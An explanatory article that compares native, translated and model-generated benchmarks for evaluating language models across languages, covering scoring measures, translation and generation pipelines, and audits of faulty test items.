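# Synthetic versus native benchmarks for evaluating language models

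## Native, translated and generated benchmarks

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score summarizes how many it gets right. Developers publish these scores, leaderboards rank models by them, and people who want to use a model in Danish or Swahili look for a score in that language. For many languages, nobody has written questions for this purpose, so they are either translated, mostly from English, or generated by a language model from a text in the language. Researchers are still studying how well scores on these tests can substitute for scores on tests written by speakers of the language, and the answer seems to vary a good deal from one test to another.

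Nielsen's *danish-citizen-tests* is a native benchmark of 720 questions from the Danish citizenship and permanent-residence tests of 2016 to 2023. The summer 2020 citizenship test, for example, included the question *Må en dommer bære religiøse symboler i en retssal i Danmark?* (may a judge wear religious symbols in a Danish courtroom?). The options were yes and no, and the correct answer is no.

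A test maker without such an exam might translate an English question, such as "How many justices sit on the United States Supreme Court?" In Danish it becomes *Hvor mange dommere sidder der i USA's højesteret?* and the answer is still nine. The Danish may be flawless, but the question is about the United States. The test maker could instead give a language model the Danish Wikipedia article on Højesteret, Denmark's supreme court, and ask for a question that the article answers. The model might write *Hvornår blev Højesteret oprettet?* (when was Højesteret founded?), with 1661 as the answer. That question is about Denmark, but it may not be one that any Dane would think to ask.

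A native benchmark is a test whose questions people wrote in the target language, for speakers of that language. Translated and generated benchmarks are both synthetic. A translated benchmark consists of existing questions that a person or a machine translated into the target language. Translators sometimes also change names, places, units and customs to fit the target country, which is called localisation. A generated benchmark consists of questions that a language model wrote, usually from a source document.

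The literature uses "synthetic" more loosely than this. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, labels a set synthetic only if a machine translated it or a model wrote it, and it drops the label from one generated set because people had checked and corrected the questions. The wider sense, which also counts careful professional translations as synthetic, classifies questions by their origin rather than their quality.

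A leaderboard for one language can combine native, translated and generated benchmarks. Ingimundarson and colleagues describe one run by Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, that tests 59 models on six benchmarks. One is a reasoning test that people translated and localised, another is a science exam that a machine translated, and a third consists of 1,900 question-answer pairs that GPT-4o wrote from the Icelandic Wikipedia and people then corrected. A fourth covers grammatical errors and draws on a corpus of Icelandic writing. A reader who sees only model names and percentages could easily miss these differences.

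### From answers to a score

An item is a question together with its options, if it has any, and the answer key is the list of correct answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one option per item, and the scoring program gives 1 if the choice matches the key and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the mean score over all items.

A model that guesses at random on questions with *k* options will get about 1/*k* of them right. This chance level is 50% for the two-option question about religious symbols, 33% for a question with three options and 25% for one with four. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score on a two-option test, since (60 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.2, but nearly half of the way on a four-option test, since (60 − 25)/(100 − 25) ≈ 0.47.

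In other tests, the model answers in its own words. The chance level is then close to zero, but correctness is harder to judge. The strictest measure is exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is the same string as the key. If the key is "1661" and the model writes "in 1661", the answer scores zero. The F1 measure gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that are in the answer) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "in 1661", precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.67.

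*MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) reports F1 scores on a generated benchmark that gives the model a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in the article. The best of the six models tested averaged 55.8% across 261 languages. F1 gives credit for partly right answers, so this average is not the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

Exact match and F1 can both go wrong in languages where words change form a lot. Icelandic has *Reykjavík* in the nominative and *Reykjavíkur* in the genitive, and a model that gives the wrong form scores zero on both measures, even though it named the right city. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Microsoft Research India, makes the general point that exact match and several similar measures were developed around English and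 can be poor guides to quality in languages with rich word forms or unsettled spelling.

### A score depends on the mix of questions

Whatever the measure, a score is an average of correctness over a distribution of questions. If a test has several types of question, the expected accuracy is

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where w is the share of a type in the test and a is the model's accuracy on that type. Say a model gets 90% of school science questions right and 50% of questions on local history. On a test that is four-fifths science it will score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. On a test that is 30% science it will score 62%. Nothing about the model has changed. A difference between the mix of questions in a test and the mix it is meant to represent is a distribution shift, and a translated benchmark nearly always brings one with it, because the people who chose the questions had other test-takers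 in mind.

Native benchmarks in the same language can differ widely in how much local knowledge they require. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to label which questions in several benchmarks need cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. The share was 14.3% in a Swedish set built from the university entrance exam and professional licensing exams, and 97.8% in SwedishFacts, a set of 1,292 questions on Swedish people and events. Both sets are native Swedish, so a model has no single "native score" in a language. The sets also differ in chance level, because SwedishFacts asks for open answers and the exams are multiple choice.

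Sampling noise can also produce differences between benchmark scores. One of the native sets in the same study has only 224 Estonian exam questions. If a model would get half of all such questions right, its score on a random draw of 224 will usually fall within about 6.5 points of 50%. With 2,800 questions, the size of the study's translated set, the margin is about 1.9 points. A four-point difference between two such sets may therefore be due to chance.

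### The native-synthetic gap and rank correlation

The native-synthetic gap is a model's score on the synthetic set minus its score on the native set in the same language. A positive gap means the model does better on the synthetic questions, so relying on them would overestimate its ability, at least if the native set is the right standard. A negative gap means the synthetic questions are harder for the model. People also often use "gap" for the drop between a model's English score and its score in another language, which is a different quantity.

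A gap need not matter much for someone who only wants to choose between models. If every model gains five points from translation, the best model is still the best. What counts then is whether the two tests put the models in the same order, and rank correlation measures that. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are five models with invented scores (in %) on three tests in one language:

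| Model | Native | Translated | Gap | Generated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85 | +5 | 66 | −14 |
| B | 74 | 78 | +4 | 72 | −2 |
| C | 69 | 79 | +10 | 60 | −9 |
| D | 61 | 66 | +5 | 70 | +9 |
| E | 52 | 60 | +8 | 68 | +16 |

If there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient for *n* models is 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks) / (n(n² − 1)). Only B and C change places between the native and the translated test. Each moves by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

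Kendall's coefficient compares how two tests order each pair of models. Five models make ten pairs, so if nine pairs have the same order on both tests and one is reversed, the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. It is usually lower than Spearman's on the same data, so a Kendall's coefficient of 0.8 in one study isn't directly comparable to a Spearman's of 0.8 in another. Thellmann and colleagues use the tau-b version, which adjusts for ties, on 29 models, or 406 pairs.

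The generated test in the table, by contrast, has an average gap of exactly zero, but its ranking is useless: five pairs of models agree and five disagree, so Kendall's coefficient is 0 (Spearman's is −0.1). The translated test overstates every model's score, by 6.4 points on average, but ranks the models almost perfectly. The size of a synthetic benchmark's gap and its agreement in ranking therefore have to be measured separately. The ranking results also call for some caution, because with only five models a random ordering reaches a Kendall coefficient of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time.

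### MMLU and the case for synthetic sets

MMLU (*Massive Multitask Language Understanding*), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is the English test that people translate most often. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options, so the chance level is 25%. INSAIT's *Recovered in Translation*, a project that translated MMLU into eight Eastern and Southern European languages, reports 15,858 questions, 14,042 of them in the test set. They cover 57 subjects, from mathematics and medicine to law and history. Many of the questions come from American exams and textbooks, so a good number assume knowledge of American law, history or institutions.

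MMLU now exists in many versions. Makaryan (2024) reported in *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* that OpenAI had professional translators translate the test set into 14 languages. Cohere's *Global MMLU* covers 42 languages. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) reports that the European Commission's translation service worked with master's students in translation to localise the questions into 11 European languages. Two scores on "MMLU in German" may therefore come from different German texts.

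Cost is the most obvious reason to translate benchmarks. Ingimundarson and colleagues note that smaller languages struggle to keep up with the benchmarks available in English because writing tests by hand takes time and money. Human translation is also expensive. If a question with its options runs to 50 words and a translator charges ten cents a word, translating the MMLU test set costs about $70,000 per language. Machine translation costs a tiny fraction of that, and a model that writes new questions from Wikipedia doesn't need an English original.

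The low cost of generating questions also makes wide coverage possible. MultiWikiQA has about 1.2 million questions in 306 languages, and no team of native authors is likely to match that soon. Coverage is much narrower in safety testing, where fewer benchmarks are available. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

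The third reason, which would hold even if money were no object, is that a translated benchmark asks the same questions in every language. If a model scores 70% on Danish exams and 60% on Estonian ones, it may be worse at Estonian, or the Estonian exams may be harder, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone. Thellmann and colleagues used machine translations of the full MMLU into both languages. A model that takes both versions faces the same questions, so the subject matter is equally difficult in each, at least to the extent that the translations are equally good. This is a good reason to prefer the translated set for comparing languages. But the questions are also equally foreign in both, which is a good reason to prefer the exams for finding out how a model will serve Estonians.

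### How many tests of each kind exist

Two surveys have counted how often benchmarks are translated, and their results appear to disagree. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 2,024 computational-linguistics papers from 2021 to 2024 that contained non-English benchmarks. Of these, 61.4% used untranslated content, 13.2% used human translation, 8.8% used Google Translate and 5.0% used OpenAI's GPT models. Several other translation systems had smaller shares. By this count, translation looks like a minority practice.

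Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed 51 recent multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details from each paper, and the researchers checked them. By their count, 56% of the material is translated, 36% is native and 8% is partly adapted.

Most of the conflict comes from the unit of counting. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted pairs of a dataset and a language, so a test translated into 30 languages counts 30 times, and a native Estonian exam counts once. When they count each dataset once, 53% are original and 35% are translated, which is much closer to the earlier survey. Both results are right, because researchers write plenty of original tests, mostly for one language or a few, while a smaller number of translated tests cover very many languages. In a language picked at random, speakers are therefore more likely to encounter a translated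 test.

In the figures from Wu and colleagues, "untranslated" is a wider category than "native" as used above, since it includes sets such as one that a model wrote from Swahili news articles. The papers they surveyed also cover much more than question sets, and text classification is the most common task throughout.

In the audit, 36% of the languages appear in only one benchmark, so nobody can calculate a gap between native and synthetic scores for them. Among the languages with the fewest digital resources, only about 20% of the dataset-language pairs are native, against 35–40% overall. Evidence on how far translated tests can be trusted has to come mainly from languages like Swedish and Danish, which have both native and translated tests, because the languages that rely most on translated tests often have no native test to check them against.

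## How translated and generated question sets are made

Translated and generated benchmarks both take several steps to make, and a choice at almost any step can change the scores. The first step in translation is choosing a test, usually an English one.

### Choosing an English test

A translated test keeps the subject matter and answer key of the English original, including any wrong answers. This is one reason Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) chose GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, over MMLU, in which other researchers had found many wrong answers. GPQA is one of the ten tasks in their benchmark, *BenchMAX*, which covers English and 16 other languages, including Spanish and Telugu.

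Some questions stop making sense when translated. IFEval, another English test in BenchMAX, consists of instructions that a program can check, such as to write fewer than eight sentences. An instruction to write in capital letters would make no sense in Thai, which has no capital letters. Huang and colleagues removed the instructions that depend on a particular language and kept 429 prompts.

In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) translated five English tests, including MMLU, into 20 European languages with DeepL, a commercial translation service. ("The 2024 study" below means this paper, not the later *Gold vs. Translation*, which Klaudia Thellmann also led.) What can go wrong at the next step is especially clear with HellaSwag, another of the five, in which a model reads the start of a short scene and picks the most plausible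 ending.

### Translating questions and options together or apart

The simplest program for translating an English question and its options sends each piece to the translation service separately. One HellaSwag scene describes a cartoon and breaks off at "two men", and the ending that suits a cartoon begins "fight robots of evil". Translated into German on its own, this became *Kampfroboter des Bösen* ("combat robots of evil"), which turns the verb into a noun and no longer fits after "two men". When DeepL received the scene and the endings as one text, it produced *kämpfen gegen Roboter des Bösen*, which does fit. The 2024 study used this method, with tags between the parts so that a program could separate them afterwards.

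Even when a model translates the whole item, the options can lose the differences that make one of them right. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), strong language models translated science and programming questions into Indian languages with only a generic prompt. Most of the output was fluent, but the models sometimes weakened or dropped the word "except", which reverses the correct answer, and could translate "hypothesis" and "theory" as the same everyday word. In a genetics question with the options R, rr, Rr and RR, a script without capital letters could make several options identical. The researchers therefore wrote a separate prompt for each test, listing what had to stay unchanged, and sent each item in a single request.

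Translation can also reveal the answer through grammar. In one item from WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous sentences, the juice from a mango could not fill a cup because something was small, and the model has to choose between the mango and the cup. In Spanish, *mango* is masculine and *taza* (cup) is feminine. If the translated sentence ends in *pequeño*, the masculine form of "small", a model can pick the mango from gender agreement alone. If the translator wrote *pequeña*, the grammar would indicate the wrong answer.

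INSAIT measured how much such details matter by translating four tests again, with each question and its options in the same prompt, and running mid-sized models on the old and new versions. Averaged over the languages compared, scores rose by 3.42 points on WinoGrande, 2.35 on ARC (a school science test), 1.63 on HellaSwag and 0.94 on MMLU. INSAIT takes the rise as evidence of better translations. That is probably mostly right, but a translation that leaks answers can also raise scores. On WinoGrande, removing leaks should have lowered the scores. They rose anyway, so either the old versions had other faults that lowered scores by more than the leaks raised them, or their grammar often pointed to the wrong option.

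### Machine translation and post-editing

The next choice is who translates. BenchMAX combines machines and people, in three stages. One of the English prompts it translates, from IFEval, is for an advertisement about a car's fuel economy that must not contain the words "mileage" and "fuel". The scoring program's list of forbidden words in the target language must match the words in the translated prompt. Otherwise a model that obeys the prompt may fail the check.

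Huang and colleagues put special symbols around such words before sending the prompt to Google Translate, so a program could find them in the output. Without symbols, the program recovered 68% of the words in each of the four languages tested. With one kind of symbol, and a second kind where the first failed, it recovered 90–95%. They used GPT-4o to translate tasks with requirements that a program couldn't mark this way.

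In nearly all tasks, three native speakers who also knew English then edited each item separately. Editors of the science questions needed at least a bachelor's degree. A program checked each task's fixed requirements, and a language model scored each edited translation and explained any errors in it. Items that failed went back to the editors, and every human-edited set went through at least three rounds.

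This left three versions of each item. Huang and colleagues first had a fourth person choose one, but that person tended to pick whichever version came first, perhaps because all three were good. They replaced this person with GPT-4o-mini, which compared the versions two at a time, with each pair in both orders.

They also compared the result with raw machine translation. The table shows the scores of two models from 2024 on four tasks, in %:

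| Task | Model | Google Translate only | GPT-4o-mini only | Full BenchMAX process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.9 | 53.5 | 76.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 71.5 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Completing Python functions | Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 50.4 | 75.5 | 78.6 |
| Choosing software tools | Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0 | 43.7 | 44.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 26.7 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
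| Science questions | Llama 3.1 70B | 33.7 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 36.9 | 37.8 | 39.4 |

On instruction following, scores differ by more than 20 points depending on the process used. GPT-4o-mini sometimes carried out the English instruction instead of translating it, which ruins the item. On the science questions, scores were only 0.7 and 1.6 points higher with three human editors per item than with raw GPT-4o-mini output. Even these gains may be overstated, because the figures in the last column match BenchMAX's averages over all 17 languages, including English, and it is unclear whether the other columns include English. Post-editing seems to matter most where a program checks exact words or code, and much less for multiple-choice questions about facts.

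The 2024 study points the same way. It compared its DeepL translations with Okapi, an earlier project in which ChatGPT had translated four of the same tests. On three of these, mostly small models answered both versions in the ten languages that the two projects share. Average accuracy was about 50% on the DeepL version and 49% on the ChatGPT version, so the choice of translator hardly changed the average. (One sentence in the study reads the difference the other way round, but the study's own table and its later comparison of all the models favour DeepL.)

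Individual answers were much less stable. In 11.8% of cases a model was right only on the DeepL version, and in 10.8% only on the ChatGPT version. So more than a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Small models guess a lot, and a guess can flip for almost any reason, so stronger models would probably change less often. The changes may not cancel out in results for single questions or for a small subject within MMLU.

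### Automatic filters and native review

Few projects can pay three editors per item, so most use software to find bad translations and then correct or remove them. The important choice is what counts as good enough. The 2024 study used COMET-KIWI, a model that rates a translation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the original. The study's translations and Okapi's both averaged 0.82, but the average did not reflect the worst items. Some of those rated below 0.5 had options that DeepL had left in English or blank. Up to 2.3% of items were rated that low in Italian HellaSwag, the worst case.

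INSAIT tries to produce better translations from the start rather than reject bad ones. In its most thorough method, a model writes several translations of each item, ranks them in several rounds, and then corrects the top-ranked one. Because the model tends to favour candidates in certain positions, the order rotates between rounds so that each candidate appears in each position once. With five candidates, this takes 11 model calls per item, or about 154,000 for the MMLU test set in one language. In a test on English-Ukrainian texts, the method raised the average COMET rating from 0.827 to 0.845. Only having a model check its own translation lowered the rating slightly, to 0.821.

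Such ratings come from models, and a model's judgement can differ a lot from a native speaker's. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* is unusual in measuring this difference. A language model scored every translated item out of 100 and accepted those with at least 98. On the first attempt, 89.8% passed. A model then corrected only the faulty passages in the remaining items, and 48.5% of those items passed. The number of items with major errors fell from 1,721 to 170.

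Native speakers then reviewed all the items that still failed and a random fifth of those that had passed. They judged only 73.1% of the sampled items that had passed to be valid. By these figures, about 95% of all items passed automatically, and four-fifths of those had no human review. If the sample is representative, a native reviewer would reject roughly 20% of the translations in the finished set.

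The share of wrong answers may be lower than 20%, because reviewers also objected to English terms that the model had left in place, which may not affect a language model's performance. Reviewers seem to have had different standards. Nepali reviewers judged 95.9% of items valid but edited 60.3% of them. Tamil had the lowest share of valid items, at 46.6%. A difference that large between two languages could easily affect a comparison of their scores.

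Often people review only part of a machine-translated question set. According to INSAIT, people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated texts in Cohere's Global MMLU, and Google Translate had translated the questions and answers separately. "Human-verified" can mean that three editors checked every item or that one reviewer checked a fifth of them.

### Localisation

An accurate translation can still contain details that are foreign to its readers. The advertisement prompt in BenchMAX is about a car that does 40 miles per gallon, and the Chinese version still gives the figure in miles per gallon even after human editing, although Chinese drivers use litres per 100 kilometres. This hardly matters for a test of whether a model avoids two forbidden words.

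Localising the prompt would make it more natural, but the Chinese and Hungarian versions would then differ in more than language. In science questions, changing the units can alter the problem. If a question uses 32 °F as the freezing point of water, a translator who converts that temperature also has to convert every number that depends on it, including those in the options. The localised MMLU from the European Commission's translation service therefore has questions that suit each country better but are somewhat less comparable across languages.

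### From article to question in MultiWikiQA

Several tools, including YourBench, have a model write questions from documents. Smart's MultiWikiQA does this in 306 languages, using a slightly modified version of the method that Simonsen, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) developed for Faroese in *FoQA*.

The documents are Wikipedia articles from a November 2023 copy of the site. Smart gave each article to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for two to ten questions with answers, depending on the article's length. The answers had to be short, all different, and match the article's text exactly, including capital letters. Asking for several questions at once saves money and adds variety, because the model is more likely to write a new question when its input includes the ones it has already written.

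Take the Danish article on Højesteret again. The following questions are invented for illustration and don't come from the dataset. The model might return these three pairs:

- *Hvornår blev Højesteret oprettet?* (when was Højesteret founded?), with the answer "1661"
- *Hvem oprettede Højesteret?* (who founded Højesteret?), with the answer "Frederik 3."
- *Hvor holder Højesteret til?* (where is Højesteret based?), with the answer "Christiansborg slot"

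A program then checks that each pair has the right format and that the answer occurs in the article. If the article has "Christiansborg Slot", with a capital S, the program rejects the third pair, even though the answer is correct. The program also doesn't check whether an answer fits its question. If the model had given 1849, the year of Denmark's first democratic constitution, as the founding date, the pair would have passed as long as 1849 appeared in the article.

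Smart then had Gemini reword each remaining question as much as possible without changing its meaning. A question that repeats the article's own words is easy, since a model only has to find the sentence that looks most like it. The first question might become *Hvilket år blev Danmarks øverste domstol grundlagt?* (what year was Denmark's highest court established?), which takes some knowledge of Danish, or at least of synonyms, to answer.

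In this pass Gemini saw the question but not the article, which limited how it could rephrase the question. Simonsen and colleagues illustrate rephrasing with a text that says Jane Smith is an executive and her bike is red. "What colour is Jane Smith's bike?" becomes "What colour is the executive's bicycle?" Their prompt also gave the model only the question, so it could change "bike" to "bicycle" but had no way to know that Jane Smith was an executive. Højesteret is famous enough for a model to know what it is, but the people in many smaller articles are not.

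Rewording can also change a question's meaning. If Gemini replaced *oprettet* (founded) with *opført* (built), the question would be about a building, and the answer, 1661, would be wrong. The answers were checked before the rewording, so no later step would catch the error.

Neither MultiWikiQA nor FoQA measured how rewording changes scores. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a way to do so. A model rewords a question in ways that should keep its meaning, another model confirms that the answer is still the same, and the researchers record whether the tested model's answer flips. Flips from wrong to right are called positive drift, and flips from right to wrong are called negative drift. Suppose a model scores 60% on the original questions. If at least one variation flips its answer from right to wrong on 8% of all the questions, and from wrong to right on another 11%, its score could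 be anywhere between 52% and 71%, depending on the wording. The DeepL and ChatGPT translations showed much the same pattern of flips in both directions.

Smart stopped at 5,000 questions per language, or earlier if the articles ran out, as they did in 101 languages. The total is 1,220,757 questions, so those 101 languages average about 1,900 each. Cree has 33 questions and Cheyenne has 25, so a single question changes a model's score by about three points in Cree and four in Cheyenne.

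### Checking the generated questions

Simonsen and colleagues had a native speaker check 4,130 of the questions that GPT-4-turbo had written in Faroese. Only 1,759 (43%) were correct as they stood. In another 1,908 the question was faulty, in 222 the answer was wrong, and the checker corrected the remaining 241. The published test consists of the 2,000 correct and corrected items. Most of the faults were grammatical. The model used the wrong gender, left out the preposition before a year, and inserted Icelandic words.

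Because checking every question in 306 languages would have been a very large job, Smart surveyed volunteers from social media. They rated 50 random questions in a language they spoke, from one star (not natural at all) to three stars (a natural question). The survey had 156 respondents, about five per language, and the average rating was above two in all 30 languages covered. These included Udmurt, Bashkir and Faroese, which have fewer than a million native speakers each.

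However, two stars meant that a question sounded mostly natural but "a particular part of the question" looked wrong. A language could therefore average two stars even if every question contained a mistake. *FoQA* rejected questions for any grammatical error, so its high rejection rate doesn't necessarily conflict with the good ratings for Faroese in *MultiWikiQA*. Different models also wrote the two sets of questions, which could explain some of the difference.

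The survey also measured only fluency. Smart told respondents that it didn't matter whether a question was unanswerable or needed context. Nobody rated whether the article contained the answer, whether the answer was correct, or whether rewording had changed the meaning. The invented question above, *Hvornår blev Højesteret opført?*, would deserve three stars. Ingimundarson and colleagues have since audited the Icelandic questions. Most of the other languages had no survey and, as far as the published evaluation shows, no other human check.

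### What MultiWikiQA's scores show

Smart ran six models on the 261 languages with at least 1,184 questions. The two Mistral models, with 24 billion parameters, averaged F1 scores of 55.8% and 54.7%, and the two Llama models, with 8 billion, 52.4% and 47.3%. The last two were encoders, much smaller models that can't follow instructions and had to learn the task from 1,024 example questions in each language. They averaged 23.8% and 20.2%. Here are the scores of three models in some of the languages, in %:

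| Language | Mistral Small 3.1 (instruct) | Llama 3.1 8B (instruct) | Multilingual-E5 (encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.5 | 71.4 | 30.6 |
| Danish | 77.1 | 74.2 | 33.1 |
| Welsh | 90.6 | 89.2 | 49.4 |
| Standard Arabic | 65.8 | 59.6 | 27.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 71.9 | 60.4 | 52.9 |
| Waray (Philippines) | 58.5 | 48.8 | 59.0 |
| Tibetan | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

As one would expect, the models do well in English and Danish and very badly in Tibetan. But Mistral's model scores higher in Welsh than in English, and a small encoder scores almost twice as high in Waray as in English. The articles are a more likely explanation for these results than better reading ability. A program called Lsjbot wrote most of the Waray Wikipedia from templates, and the Egyptian Arabic and Welsh editions also contain many articles that people produced with automated tools. If hundreds of articles have the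 same few sentences with different names and dates, an encoder can learn from 1,024 examples where the answer usually is.

A MultiWikiQA score of 59% in Waray may reflect the Waray Wikipedia more than the model's ability in Waray. Translated tests avoid this particular problem because their questions are the same in every language. On MultiWikiQA, comparing two models in the same language is much safer than comparing two languages.

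### What the source passes on and what the model adds

The source articles determine a generated benchmark's topics and the length and style of its texts, while the prompt and the model determine the kinds of questions. GPT-4o classified 34% of the questions in FoQA as being about people, 26% about objects, 18% about times, 15% about places and 7% about everything else. Short answers that appear word for word in a text are mostly names, dates and things. They rarely explain why something happened, so this method will produce few "why" questions in any language.

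The model also writes the answer key. This is probably the most important difference from translation, where a person has normally written the key before any model handles the question. A translator's mistakes can make a key wrong, but a bilingual reviewer can check the translation against the English original. A generated question has no original, so the reviewer has to read the article, decide what the answer is, and judge whether a speaker would understand the question. Few small languages have enough people with the time to do that.

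Models used for translation also sometimes change the questions. The Indic team found that strong models silently corrected mistakes in the English programming questions. If a description called for a dictionary but the accompanying code expected a list, the translation might use "list". The corrected question is better, but it is no longer the same question, so a model's Hindi score may be higher than its English score for a reason unrelated to Hindi.

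A model may also find its own questions easier than other people's. Simonsen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-turbo, which had written the Faroese questions, by comparing its scores before and after a native speaker corrected them. It scored significantly higher on the corrected versions. At least in this small set, any advantage from familiar phrasing was smaller than the harm from bad Faroese.

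## Faulty questions and what they do to scores

Test makers rarely check every question, so some published questions are faulty. Counting them requires people who know the language to read the questions, which has been done for Icelandic but not for most languages.

### An audit of the Icelandic tests

Ingimundarson and colleagues sampled 12 tests used by the two public Icelandic leaderboards, Miðeind's and the one from EuroEval, a project that covers 18 European languages. They took a random tenth of each test, up to 250 questions. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, then labelled every question as valid, flawed or severely flawed. "Flawed" meant errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary. "Severely flawed" covered wrong answers and plainly bad machine translation. Here are six of the tests:

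| Test | How people or models made it | Questions read | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | None valid | 0.22 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | Under 10% valid | 0.31 |
| ARC (EuroEval) | Machine translation | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed | 0.39 |
| ARC (Miðeind) | Machine translation, names localised | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed | 0.61 |
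| MultiWikiQA | Generated from Wikipedia | 250 | Fewer than half valid | 0.71 |
| WinoGrande | Human translation, localised | 109 | None severely flawed | 0.54 |

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the three linguists always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The audit used a version that counts a disagreement between "flawed" and "severely flawed" as smaller than one between "valid" and "severely flawed". Alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across all 12 tests.

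The agreement figure for HellaSwag looks worse than it is, because the three linguists disagreed only about how bad the questions were, and none of them found a valid one. The MMLU result is much less certain. The researchers drew on a part of the test with only 277 questions and had 28 to read, and the confidence interval for agreement runs from 0.01 to 0.62. The Icelandic MMLU may well be bad, but this sample is too small to tell how bad.

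Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, so the difference between 20% and 55% valid probably comes from its instructions and the checks afterwards. One question in EuroEval's published data is the word *gös* (gases) repeated 399 times. EuroEval's own code skips very repetitive questions, but anyone else who downloads the data gets this one. Another question reads *Hvaða mótefni er bi-flagellate autotroph?* Half of it is still in English, and "protist", a kind of simple organism, has been translated as *mótefni*, which means "antibody". Miðeind's translator replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, so a question about Louis Pasteur's way of treating milk is now about Louis Guðmundsson.

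The result for MultiWikiQA is consistent with the survey described above, in which volunteers gave its Icelandic questions about 2.68 stars out of three, because the volunteers rated only fluency. For example, the linguists found a fluent question, based on an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, that asks which married couple had the son Sigurjón Nordal. The article doesn't mention any Sigurjón, and the answer key gives Salvör's parents.

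Some of these figures may overstate the problem. The linguists knew which tests came from machines, and they were writing a paper about flawed benchmarks. Their labels also don't separate factual errors from clumsy Icelandic, and a model can often answer a clumsy question. I would trust the large differences, such as the one between HellaSwag and WinoGrande, more than any single percentage.

### Faults in tests that people made

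Questions produced by people can also be faulty. Belebele is a reading test in 122 language varieties, and its makers say that experts translated it without machine help. One Icelandic question has countries as its options, and the correct one is Turkey, but the translation uses *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*. Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt that any fluent translator would write that, and suspect that some translators used machine translation anyway.

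Other faults arose when people reused good material for a purpose it didn't suit. ScaLA tests whether a model can recognise ungrammatical sentences. Its maker took real sentences, deleted a word or swapped two neighbouring ones, and marked the results as ungrammatical. One Icelandic sentence, from a parliamentary speech, contains the phrase *í þessu frumvarpi* (in this bill). Deleting *frumvarpi* leaves "in this", and the sentence is still grammatical, so a model that judges it correctly is marked wrong. Another test, drawn from a corpus of proofread texts, counts any correction as a grammatical error. In the audit's sample, 39 of those corrections were only stylistic.

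MGSM (*Multilingual Grade School Math*) is a set of 250 school maths problems in English, which professional translators put into ten other languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that some of the German translations changed the correct answer. One dropped the "not" from "How many girls are not in the girl scout?", and another changed an orange that costs "5 less" than a watermelon to one that costs five times less.

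Native tests can be faulty too. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* audited MILU, a collection of questions from Indian examinations, and removed 2,234 incomplete questions and another 480 that referred to a missing figure or passage. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version. Comparing scores on translated questions with scores on the old MILU would therefore have made the translated questions look about 1.5 points easier than they were, relative to sound native ones.

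The same team found faults in the scoring software of IndicIFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions in Indian languages. One program counts how often a letter appears in an answer, but it replaced letters outside the basic Latin alphabet with random Latin ones. A model that followed the prompt exactly could therefore fail, and the error would not be visible in the score. The part of IndicIFEval that people wrote in Indian languages had many more flagged items than the translated part.

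### Translation errors that change the question

Translation errors can lower models' scores. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, used Microsoft's Azure Translator to translate 1,194 MMLU questions on philosophy, US foreign policy and miscellaneous topics into Spanish, and gave both versions to GPT-4. One question asks for an English landscape painter, and the correct answer is John Constable. Azure translated his name as Juan Alguacil (*alguacil* means "constable"), and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds instead. In other questions, Azure translated Stephen King as Esteban Rey.

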